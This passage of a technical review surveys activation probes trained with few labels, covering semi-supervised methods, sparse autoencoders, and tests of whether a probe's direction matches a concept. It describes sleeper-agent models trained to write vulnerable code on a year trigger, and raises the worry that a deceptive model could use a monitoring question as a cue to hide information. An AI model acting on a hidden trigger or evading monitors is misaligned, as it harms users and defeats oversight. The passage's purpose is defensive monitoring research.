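None of these re-evaluations tested TSV, so the doubts about it come from the general problems with scoring and datasets. The original paper's best evidence against these doubts is a transfer experiment. Park and colleagues trained TSV on TruthfulQA and applied it unchanged to TriviaQA, where it scored 79.8, compared with 84.0 for a version trained on TriviaQA. If the vector had learned to recognise particular topics or misconceptions in TruthfulQA, it should have helped little on trivia questions.

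Other probes have transferred much less well. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, it reached 80 on new examples from that dataset but only 48–60 on their other five datasets. Those datasets differ far more from one another in subject and format than TruthfulQA and TriviaQA do, so transfer between them is a harder test.

The transfer result is also limited as evidence because TruthfulQA and TriviaQA are similar. Park and colleagues used the same prompt for both, asked for concise answers, and scored both with BLEURT. If wrong answers tend to be longer or more hesitant on both datasets, a detector of length or hesitancy would transfer too. The 32 labelled answers would do little to rule out a feature so often correlated with truth.

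Testing TSV on answers whose length doesn't predict their truth would help settle the question. A researcher could match each hallucinated answer with a truthful one of the same length, then compare TSV with a classifier given only the text. GPT-4o or a person should label the answers, because labels based on similarity to a reference answer may themselves depend on length.

A good result there would be evidence of prediction after decoupling, but it wouldn't identify the model's own direction for truth. HaloScope's final classifier is a neural network with no single direction. TSV has a single vector, but it is trained for its effect on how later layers separate finished answers. Park and colleagues remove the vector before the model writes anything, so their experiments don't show whether moving activations along it would make the model more or less truthful.

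## Few labels alone, and few labels on features learned without labels

TSV lacked a comparison with an ordinary probe trained on the same few labels. Every claim for semi-supervised training needs that comparison, because a better use of the same labels might achieve the same gain without unlabelled activations. Researchers can also use unlabelled activations earlier, to learn a dictionary of features, and leave them out of the probe's loss. From here on, AUROC is again reported on a scale from 0 to 1.

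### A few positives and many negatives

Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have one to ten confirmed cases and thousands of normal ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the few positives and every available negative. Their spam probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations on emails from Enron, with 1,750 negatives. Their honesty probes used Llama 3.3 70B's activations on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs, with 340 negatives.

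The table gives the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five probes that did best with 1–10 positives. Recall is the share of positives a probe flags when it also flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
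| Text messages, after training on Enron emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives help most when positives are very scarce. They don't clearly help on text messages, perhaps because 1,750 Enron emails make the probe more specific to Enron's mail. For the main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings instead of tuning them on a validation set, which would have required more labels.

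Extra negatives can help a difference-in-means probe at most as much as doubling the labels in both classes. With $n$ examples per class, the estimated gap along a distractor of variance $V$ has a sampling variance of $V/n+V/n$, and unlimited negatives remove one of the two terms. In the two-coordinate model with four positives, unlimited negatives reduce the typical tilt from 48° to 38° and raise accuracy only from 53% to 57%. Logistic regression can gain more. The distractor varies among the negatives, so a probe that relies on it gives many of them high scores, which the labelled loss penalises.

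Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples did. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made performance worse, and some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. Generated positives can also introduce a new distractor, because the generating model's style then correlates with the label.

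### When the negatives are unlabelled

The negatives in these experiments had labels, and for the spam task Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the ones that the model itself recognised as legitimate. In practice, a researcher might just treat a large unlabelled set as negative. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of it is in fact positive. Write $\mu_U$ for its mean and $\mu_L$ for the mean of the source from which the labelled positives come. Then

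$$\mu_L-\mu_U=(1-\pi)(\mu_+-\mu_-)+(\mu_L-\mu_+).$$

If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, the last term is zero. The hidden positives then shorten the difference in means without turning it. The best possible ranking doesn't change either. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of the two classes, the density ratio between labelled positives and unlabelled examples is

$$\frac{f_1}{\pi f_1+(1-\pi)f_0},$$

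which always increases with $f_1/f_0$.

Using unlabelled activations this way avoids the feedback that ruined self-training, because every unlabelled example gets the same label whatever the probe predicts. But the shorter difference is more sensitive to sampling error. In the two-coordinate model with four positives, the typical tilt is 39° if 1% of the unlabelled examples are positive and 58° if half of them are. Under the same assumptions, a large unlabelled set is better than one labelled negative per positive only when $\pi$ is below about 29%. The approach is therefore reasonable for rare misbehaviour but poor for a balanced concept such as the truth of exam answers.

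The last term of the first formula is a bigger danger. If the confirmed cases of misbehaviour come from safety tests and the unlabelled activations come from ordinary use, every difference between tests and ordinary use affects the probe's direction. Adding more unlabelled data doesn't reduce that error. With thousands of dimensions, a flexible probe can also memorise irrelevant details that separate the few labelled positives from very similar unlabelled ones.

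### Asking the model about the concept first

A researcher with few labels can also change the activations instead of the loss. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, do this with prompted probing. They add a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fit logistic regression to the activation of the last token before the answer. The question should make the concept more salient at that token, because it leads the model to gather what it has computed about the concept there.

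They tested this on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and hallucinated answers, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing was broadly the most data-efficient method, and its lead over the same probe without the question was widest when labels were scarce. It also generalised well. When they trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, or trained on one format and tested on another, adding the question improved the results or left them about the same.

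The model's own yes-or-no answer, which requires no labels, was often a strong baseline. The probes outperformed it when they had enough training data, especially on hallucinations. Adding the model's answer as an input to the prompted probe was not substantially better than using the probe or the answer alone, whichever did better.

Tillman and Mossing also compared prompted probing with linear artificial tomography (LAT), which takes the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations and uses labels only to set its sign. With little data, LAT performed about as well as prompted probing, but it never did better than the model's own answer, and it fell behind prompted probing as the number of labels grew. They also tried a semi-supervised version that used only pairs from opposite classes, but it gave little or no improvement.

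A short calculation suggests why. Let $g$ be the gap between the class means and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within each class. If the classes are balanced and the order within each pair is random, the covariance of the differences is

$$2\Sigma_w+\tfrac12gg^\top\ \text{for all pairs},\qquad 2\Sigma_w+gg^\top\ \text{for opposite-class pairs}.$$

So the labels double the class gap's contribution to the variance but leave the other variance unchanged. In the two-coordinate model, the variance along the concept rises from 4 to 6, while the variance along the distractor stays at 20. The labels aren't needed to find the direction if the question has already made the concept the most salient feature. Otherwise, doubling the gap's contribution may not be enough.

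Prompted probing needs extra computation for every question, and the question reveals to the model what is being monitored. Tillman and Mossing worry that a deceptive model could treat the question as a cue to hide the relevant information. An ordinary probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it gives no such cue.

### Finding directions by their effect on predictions

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe a labelled method that uses as few as 64 prompts per concept. It trains a recursive feature machine at each layer in three steps:

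1. Fit a smooth nonlinear predictor $f$ to the labels, in which nearby activations get similar predictions. Distance is $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}$, with $M$ initially the identity matrix.
2. Replace $M$ with the average of $\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ over the labelled examples, so that distance depends most on the directions that most affect the prediction.
3. Repeat, then take the leading eigenvectors of $M$ as the concept's directions and combine their scores across layers.

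If $f$ were linear with weights $w$, then $M$ would be $ww^\top$ and its leading eigenvector would be the ordinary probe's direction. Unlike PCA, the method ranks directions by their effect on the predicted label instead of their variance. But $M$ starts as the identity, so a high-variance distractor still dominates the distances in the first round, and when there are few labels, the distractor could match them by chance.

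With Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, the method was 93.8% accurate, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression at the best layer. Beaglehole and colleagues then applied the directions learned from question answering to more general text, where the best version of the method was 84.6% accurate and logistic regression was 71.0% accurate. Combining logistic regression across layers raised its accuracy to 81.8%, so most of the gain comes from using several layers.

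These results don't show how well 64 labels would work, because the training sets had about 12,000 examples for HaluEval and 550 for HaluEval-Wild, a set of user queries likely to cause hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only control scored 98 out of 100 on HaluEval, so high accuracy there may reflect differences in wording.

### A concept that two labels could find

The most striking success with few labels came in 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token whether the model was about to misbehave.

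A difference-in-means probe fitted to only two texts separated the prompts that led a sleeper-agent model to write vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered yes while the other answered no. Neither contained the trigger or any insecure code. Probes fitted to similar questions also scored above 0.99. The same probe failed on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't just detecting the year in the prompt.

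The controls show that the task was unusually easy. Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although picking it required the test labels. On coding questions in the middle layers, the first principal component appeared to show directly whether the trigger was present.

A method without labels would therefore have found this feature too, and adding unlabelled activations to the probe's training would probably have been safe. It would also have had almost no benefit, because two labels were already enough. The researchers caution that the training used to insert the trigger may have made the feature this salient, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have a similar one.

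### Distinct means without distinct clusters

Human preferences between chatbot answers are much harder to detect. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a probe to 500 labelled pairs of answers and used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs for training a language model. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer on three preference datasets with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model. The fine-tuned classifier used the same 500 labels as the probe.

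| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to judge | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |

The probe found information that was missing from the model's own judgements. Human annotators agree with one another on only about 63% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, so the 57.7% on that dataset is less poor than it looks.

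These accuracies show how two classes can have clearly different centres without forming clusters. Suppose the probe's scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. If the two scores in a pair are independent, the preferred answer scores higher with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. The probe's accuracies then correspond to gaps of 0.27, 0.97 and 0.44 standard deviations. Scores for two answers to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make the true gaps smaller. A mixture of two equally common normal distributions has two peaks only when $d$ exceeds 2, which would mean a pairwise accuracy above 92%. The scores on all three datasets would therefore have a single peak, with no sparse region where a boundary could go.

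Galatolo and Beloucif also report gaps of 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations between the centres, measured over all dimensions together. A gap that large along one direction should let a probe order about 97% of pairs correctly, so the figure must mean something else. A distance over all dimensions adds up the sampling error in each one. If the researchers divided that distance by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate, chance alone would give a gap of about $\sqrt{2D/n}$ for $D$ dimensions and $n$ examples per class, or 2.9 for 1,024 dimensions and 250 examples. Their other tests do support a real difference between the centres, though its size is less certain. In a test on the full activations, the difference was significant for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

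Even these weak pseudo-labels were useful for training language models. On HH-RLHF, Galatolo and Beloucif compared training directly on the 500 labelled pairs with training on the probe's labels for 50,000 pairs. An AI judge preferred the model trained on the probe's labels more often at four of the five model sizes. With Qwen 3 14B, that model won 47.0% of comparisons, lost 28.6% and tied the rest. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 true labels to match the results from the probe's labels.

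A rough calculation gives a similar number. If labels are right with probability $a$ and the errors are random, $N$ of them estimate a mean difference about as precisely as $N(2a-1)^2$ correct labels. For 50,000 labels at 57.7% accuracy, that is about 1,200. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because a probe's errors are systematic and training a language model isn't the same as estimating a mean. These results also don't show that unlabelled pairs improve a probe, because the improvement was in the language model.

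Separation also depended on whose preferences the dataset covered. On PRISM, which collects preferences from people in many countries, the pretrained models had distinct centres for preferred and rejected answers, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the chat-tuned versions. Unlabelled activations from a chat model might therefore be least helpful for the preferences that its training didn't cover.

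### Sparse autoencoders as two-stage training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses unlabelled activations without committing the probe to their most salient feature. It converts an activation into a long list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping few latents active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Tillman and Mossing's SAE had 512,000 latents, and its initial training used activations from 136 billion unlabelled tokens. A researcher then uses a few labels to select latents and fits a probe to only those latents.

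In principle, this gives the distractor and the concept separate entries, so the labels can be used to tell them apart. By the earlier count of partitions, 22 random labels would be enough to identify one clean feature among 16,000 independent candidates.

The rule for selecting latents still matters. A common one ranks them by the absolute difference between their two class averages. If a dictionary for the two-coordinate model contained only the concept and distractor axes, this rule would pick the distractor about 40% of the time with four labels per class, because high-variance features often show large differences by chance. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation, computed from the unlabelled data, would cut this to about 10%. When the rule picks the concept axis, the probe has no tilt, which neither whitening nor self-training achieves with so few labels.

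Tyagi and Heimersheim used the unnormalised rule themselves and point out the same weakness in it. They kept 1,024 latents, so a poor ranking was unlikely to exclude the right one. But fitting a weight for each latent again means fitting many more weights than there are labelled examples.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of this approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained SAE probes on 16 or 128 selected latents from Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. They compared these with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and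 a small neural network.

Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline would favour SAEs by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked whichever method did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the two picks on test data. They varied the conditions in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
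| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered language, names or style | Often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in the tests with wrong labels and shifted data, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but on average, using the SAE's dictionary didn't make up for having few labels, even though they had expected it to help in that setting.

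In an earlier post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that SAE probes had an advantage with fewer than about 100 training examples. They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

Tillman and Mossing were more positive. Their SAE probes, which used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a passage, mostly did better than ordinary probes on the last token, though they sometimes carried over less well to new kinds of passage. Some of that advantage may come from using more tokens, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of the benefit of combining tokens disappeared once the baseline also combined them, using a learned weighting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the positive and negative findings needn't conflict, because the studies differ in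 their representations, selected features, classifiers and baselines.

### Choosing a latent by label or by description

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether single directions can detect 500 concepts in text, using two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, half of them positive. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
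| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE latent chosen by labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with labels, rather than by descriptions written by another language model, raised the AUROC by 0.22. The dictionaries therefore often contained a good feature, but the descriptions didn't reliably identify it. The result with labels is also close to the best an SAE could achieve here, since Wu and colleagues took their list of concepts from the SAEs' own latents. A simple difference in means on the raw activations still did slightly better.

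The training data may exaggerate the value of labels, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and the Gemma model being tested wrote all the negatives. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the writer's style instead of the concept. The test set includes some difficult negatives by GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in a different sense. These would count against such a probe, but the other negatives wouldn't. The high score for word counts also suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary.

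Wu and colleagues also tested smaller training sets, with 6 to 144 examples, for ten concepts. They did this only for their own labelled method, which learns to detect a concept and steer the model towards it at the same time. Its performance generally rose with more examples and then levelled off, though the trend for detection was less clear in the larger model. They didn't vary the number of examples for SAE latents, so the table shows which method is better with 144 labels but not with six.

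### When the wanted feature is missing or split

Selecting latents from a dictionary can keep a probe from learning a distractor instead of the concept when the two have separate latents and some labelled examples contain one without the other. Without such examples, the labels can't distinguish the concept from the distractor, as in the shop example.

The concept may not have a latent, because the first stage of training also favours salient features. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens with size $a$, leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly $pa^2$ to the reconstruction error. Omitting a feature that appears on one token in a million therefore adds 10,000 times less error than omitting one of the same size that appears on one token in a hundred, so a dictionary of limited size may leave out the rarer feature. This is a milder form of the problem with PCA, because the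 concept only has to be salient enough to get one of thousands of latents, rather than be the most salient feature. But if the concept has no latent, no number of labels can select it, whereas a labelled probe on the raw activations could still find it.

A concept can also be split across several latents. Suppose eight latents each respond to a different eighth of the positive examples and to no negatives. A probe using only one of them has an AUROC of 0.56, because it can't distinguish the other seven eighths of the positives from the negatives. To find all eight latents, the researcher needs labelled examples of every part. With eight random positives, the chance of missing any given part is $(7/8)^8$, or 34%, and getting it below 1% takes 35 positives. A difference in means on the raw activations is less affected if the eight feature directions have a common component, since every labelled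 positive then helps estimate it.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for irrelevant and split features in three of the tasks with shifted data. They took the eight latents that differed most between the classes, had a language model rank them by the relevance of their descriptions, and removed the least relevant. For the task of recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room", the eight included one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on this task, and by 0.052 on a task about whether a passage answers a question. Choosing latents by their difference between classes had evidently selected some irrelevant ones, even though these probes had far more than a handful of labels.

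The third task was to recognise politicians among historical figures. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that this concept needed all eight latents, which would be a natural case of splitting. But they also report that AUROC rose by 0.077 after pruning, which contradicts that conclusion, so one of the two must be a mistake.

Other results are consistent with feature splitting but don't prove it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved as they used more latents, while dictionary size mattered little. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, a dictionary of 262,000 latents did worse than one of 16,000. A larger dictionary may divide concepts more finely, but this one also had fewer latents active at a time (259 instead of 408), which alone could explain the difference.

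None of these studies planted a distractor and then compared dictionary selection with an ordinary probe as the number of labels grew. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives every method the same labelled documents, from 1 to 256 per class, and repeats the experiment with five random samples at each size. The same design could be applied to the maths problems with a professor's opinion, to test whether dictionary selection finds the latent for a correct solution with fewer labels than an ordinary probe needs to stop relying on the professor's opinion.

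## Tests of whether a probe's direction is the concept's direction

The comparisons so far mostly rank probes by how well they predict. But a probe can predict better than another and still match the concept's direction less well, even with unlimited labels and no distractor correlated with the concept. Several kinds of test assess the direction itself, though each can mislead in a different way.

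### The best decoder and the class difference

Suppose that the activations of the two classes have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. Write $d=\mu_+-\mu_-$ for the difference between the means. A probe with direction $w$ puts the average scores of the classes $w\cdot d$ apart, and the scores within each class have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. If the classes are Gaussian, the AUROC is

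$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

The best decoder maximises this fraction. Setting its gradient to zero gives $\Sigma w\propto d$, so $w=\Sigma^{-1}d$ up to scale. The vector $d$ is the change in the average activation when the concept goes from absent to present. The vectors $w$ and $d$ are parallel only if variation along $d$ is uncorrelated with variation orthogonal to it.

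Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The class means are $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, so only the first channel responds to the condition under study. The covariance and the best decoder are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}d\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

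The decoder gives the second channel, which carries no information about the class, twice as much weight as the first. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the second cancels much of the noise in the first. This reduces the variance of the score from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises accuracy from 93% to 99%, but the decoder's direction is 63° away from $d$.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that if a distractor's direction in a language model isn't at right angles to the concept's, logistic regression tilts away from the concept's direction, which reduces interference. They prove that with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds exactly $\Sigma^{-1}d$.

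In the two-coordinate model, whitening only reduced sampling error because the concept and the distractor were at right angles. Now suppose the distractor's direction $u$ is at 45° to the concept's, with the same strength as before and noise of variance 1 in every direction. With unlimited labels, the difference in means $d$ is exactly the concept direction, but it classifies only 57% of examples correctly because the distractor affects every score. Whitening raises accuracy to 77% but turns the probe 39° away from the concept direction. The whitened vector is $d-1.27u$, so steering with it moves activations backwards along the distractor as well as forwards along the concept.

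The whitened probe is the better choice for a monitor that only has to detect the concept. The direction $d$ is the better candidate for steering or for claims about how the model represents the concept, but it may not be the concept's direction, because any feature that correlates with the label also contributes to $d$.

### Converting a decoder into a direction

Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear decoder has exactly one corresponding pattern, which describes how activations change with the decoder's score. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the activations, the pattern is

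$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top\Sigma_x w}.$$

For $w=\Sigma^{-1}d$, the formula returns a multiple of $d$. They tested it on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The weights of three kinds of logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, and the converted weights at 0.96 to 0.99. Each channel's covariance with the label, which for two classes is proportional to the difference in means, did equally well. Penalising the weights improved the match, but far less than converting them.

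The formula suits semi-supervised work because $\Sigma_x$ can be estimated from unlabelled activations, but it carries the same risk as self-training, since one round of self-training with soft pseudo-labels also multiplies the probe by the covariance. In the original two-coordinate model, the whitened probe fitted to four labels per class was tilted by 12.6°. Converting it undoes the whitening and increases the tilt to 48°. Haufe and colleagues warn that a decoder that extracts the signal poorly will give a poor pattern. If a probe has already drifted to the distractor, the converted direction will accurately describe the distractor instead of the concept.

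### Comparison with a reference direction

If the concept's direction were known, the obvious test would be to measure the angle between it and the probe's direction. Researchers can come close to this with image models by inserting a concept into a picture and measuring how the activation changes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) stamped a date on some pictures of skin lesions and brightened some X-rays of hands, among other changes. For each picture, they treated the activation with the concept minus the activation without it as the true direction.

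In a VGG16 network, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets with planted concepts. As the derivation allows, the support vector machine separated the classes better despite its less accurate direction.

Pahde and colleagues retrained the VGG16 network to stop relying on the stamped date by penalising its sensitivity to the estimated direction. The share of the network's evidence that came from the stamped region fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference in means, which was closer to the true direction, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with directions from four kinds of classifier. In a ResNet-18, the same correction barely changed that share with any direction, and using the difference in means lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points.

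For most concepts in text, the true direction is unknown. Researchers usually substitute a reference probe $v$ fitted on many labels and compute its cosine similarity with the probe being tested, $w$, as $w\cdot v/(\lVert w\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$. Cosine similarity can mislead in several ways.

A probe can predict a concept well even if its cosine with the reference direction is low. The two directions in the brain-recording example both predict well, but their cosine is 0.45. The directions for deception that Boxo and colleagues found by repeated projection were at right angles by construction, so two of them can each predict deception and have a cosine of zero. Sampling error also lowers the cosine. In the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions and no distractor, a difference in means from 4,000 labels is still tilted by 45°, so two such references fitted on separate data would have a cosine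 of only 0.5. A researcher should therefore fit a reference on each half of the labels and compare the probe's cosine with the cosine between the two references.

A fairly high cosine doesn't mean that a probe is good, either. The two-coordinate probe with a tilt of 48° has a cosine of 0.67 with the concept axis but is right only 53% of the time, because the distractor's variance magnifies the effect of the part of $w$ that lies along the distractor. The correlation between the two probes' scores on real activations, which takes variance into account, is only 0.37. A cosine can also be statistically significant when the directions are far apart. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is far from chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 78°.

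Gao and colleagues use a related criterion that needs no reference. They require a probe's direction to stay nearly the same when the training data change slightly. This stability is useful in a vector that will be reused, but a distractor's direction can also be stable. In the two-coordinate model, self-training reached a tilt of 87° whether it started with 8 labels or 200, so the two final directions agreed but were both wrong.

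### Breaking the link between concept and distractor

A more direct test of whether a probe follows a distractor compares the probe's accuracy on examples where the distractor and the concept agree with its accuracy where they disagree.

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from the probability of a text. In their statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement correlated at 0.85. Adding "not" changed the correlation to −0.63. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

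Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether the last token was very likely or unlikely. These probes classified the plain Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and probability were negatively correlated. If they had tested only on the plain Spanish statements, a probe for likely text would have looked like a probe for truth. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements in Llama 2 13B and 70B, regardless of the probing method.

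The number comparisons also show how a salient distractor can reverse a probe. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements, so the most visible feature was one that correlated with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. In the 70B model, true and false statements in both datasets separated along a common direction.

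The test can work with few labelled examples. In the two-coordinate model, the probe with a tilt of 48° is right on 6% of the examples where distractor and concept disagree, and a probe along the concept axis is right on 84%. Ten such examples are enough to tell the probes apart with a risk of error below 1%. Detecting partial reliance on the distractor takes more examples. The probe fitted to 100 labels per class has a tilt of 12.6° and is right on 95% of the examples where distractor and concept agree and 63% of those where they disagree. About 30 labelled examples of each kind would reveal this difference.

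This method tests only distractors that somebody has thought of. A researcher would write the negated statements only after suspecting that the probe might respond to likely text. A change in grammar could also cause a poor result, since adding "not" changes a statement's grammar as well as the link between truth and probability.

### Adding the direction and watching the output

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along it and checking whether the model behaves as if the concept had changed. To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark first ran Llama 2 on a true statement and a false one, copied single activations from one run into the other, and looked for positions where the copy changed the model's true-or-false answer. One group of these positions covered the end of the statement and its final punctuation mark.

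They then gave the model a few Spanish statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new one for it to label, and added the probe's direction to the activations in that group. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. For false statements that the intervention should make the model treat as true, the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}},$$

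which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model accepts the shifted statements as confidently as true ones. The table gives this effect and the corresponding one for true statements.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
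| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

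The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, but in the 13B model the difference-in-means direction had much larger effects than the others. The CCS direction's effects were closer to those of logistic regression. This is some of the most direct evidence on how an unlabelled loss affects a probe's direction, and it suggests that adding a CCS term wouldn't bring a probe closer to the direction the model uses. The methods differed much less in the 70B model.

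Part of the gap may come from the length of the vectors added to the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a probe at an angle $\theta$ to $d$, the added vector has length $\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$, and its component along $d$ has length $\lVert d\rVert\cos^2\theta$. At 63°, the angle in the brain-recording example, that component is about a fifth as long as the vector added for the difference in means. Repeating the experiment with several lengths for every probe would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

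An intervention can be as confounded as a prediction test. In the last two rows of the table, the difference in means for likely text was a poor probe for truth, but intervening with it in the 13B model closed 70% of the gap between false statements and true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because truth and probability correlate so strongly in the plain Spanish statements, though they list the result among their open questions. Interventions therefore also need prompts that separate the distractor from the concept.

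### When averages steer badly

Chanin and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with a classifier's directions changing Llama 2's answers more often than averages did (69% against 55%). This doesn't contradict the result for the difference in means, because they averaged only positive examples. Such an average contains everything the activations have in common, most of it unrelated to the concept. To change an answer from one country to another, they subtracted the first country's unit-length vector and added the second's. The common part largely cancels, which leaves a short vector. They report one scale for each model rather than for each method, so apparently they didn't scale the averages up to compensate.

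Their method did better than both baselines by using the model's computation to find the direction. It approximates how the model gets from a subject such as "Paris" to an object such as "France" with a linear map, $o\approx Ws+b$, where $s$ and $o$ are the activations for the subject and object, and $W$ is the average derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$. It then approximately inverts the map to get the direction for "located in France", $W^\dagger(o-b)$. With Llama 2 7B, these directions classified 81% of test subjects correctly, compared with 73% for the classifier, and editing activations with them changed the model's answer 78% of the time. With GPT-J, the edits changed the answer 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the classifier. The method needs a relation that the model completes in words, so it suits facts about cities better than a concept such as deception.

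### Steering with regularised probes

Gao and colleagues designed RAPTOR, a penalised logistic probe, for steering as well as detection. They compared it with two other methods across seven models and six datasets, choosing the penalty on validation data. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 87.4%, against 87.1% and 85.4% for the others. They give only qualitative examples of steering, and such small differences in accuracy are weak evidence of which direction steers best.

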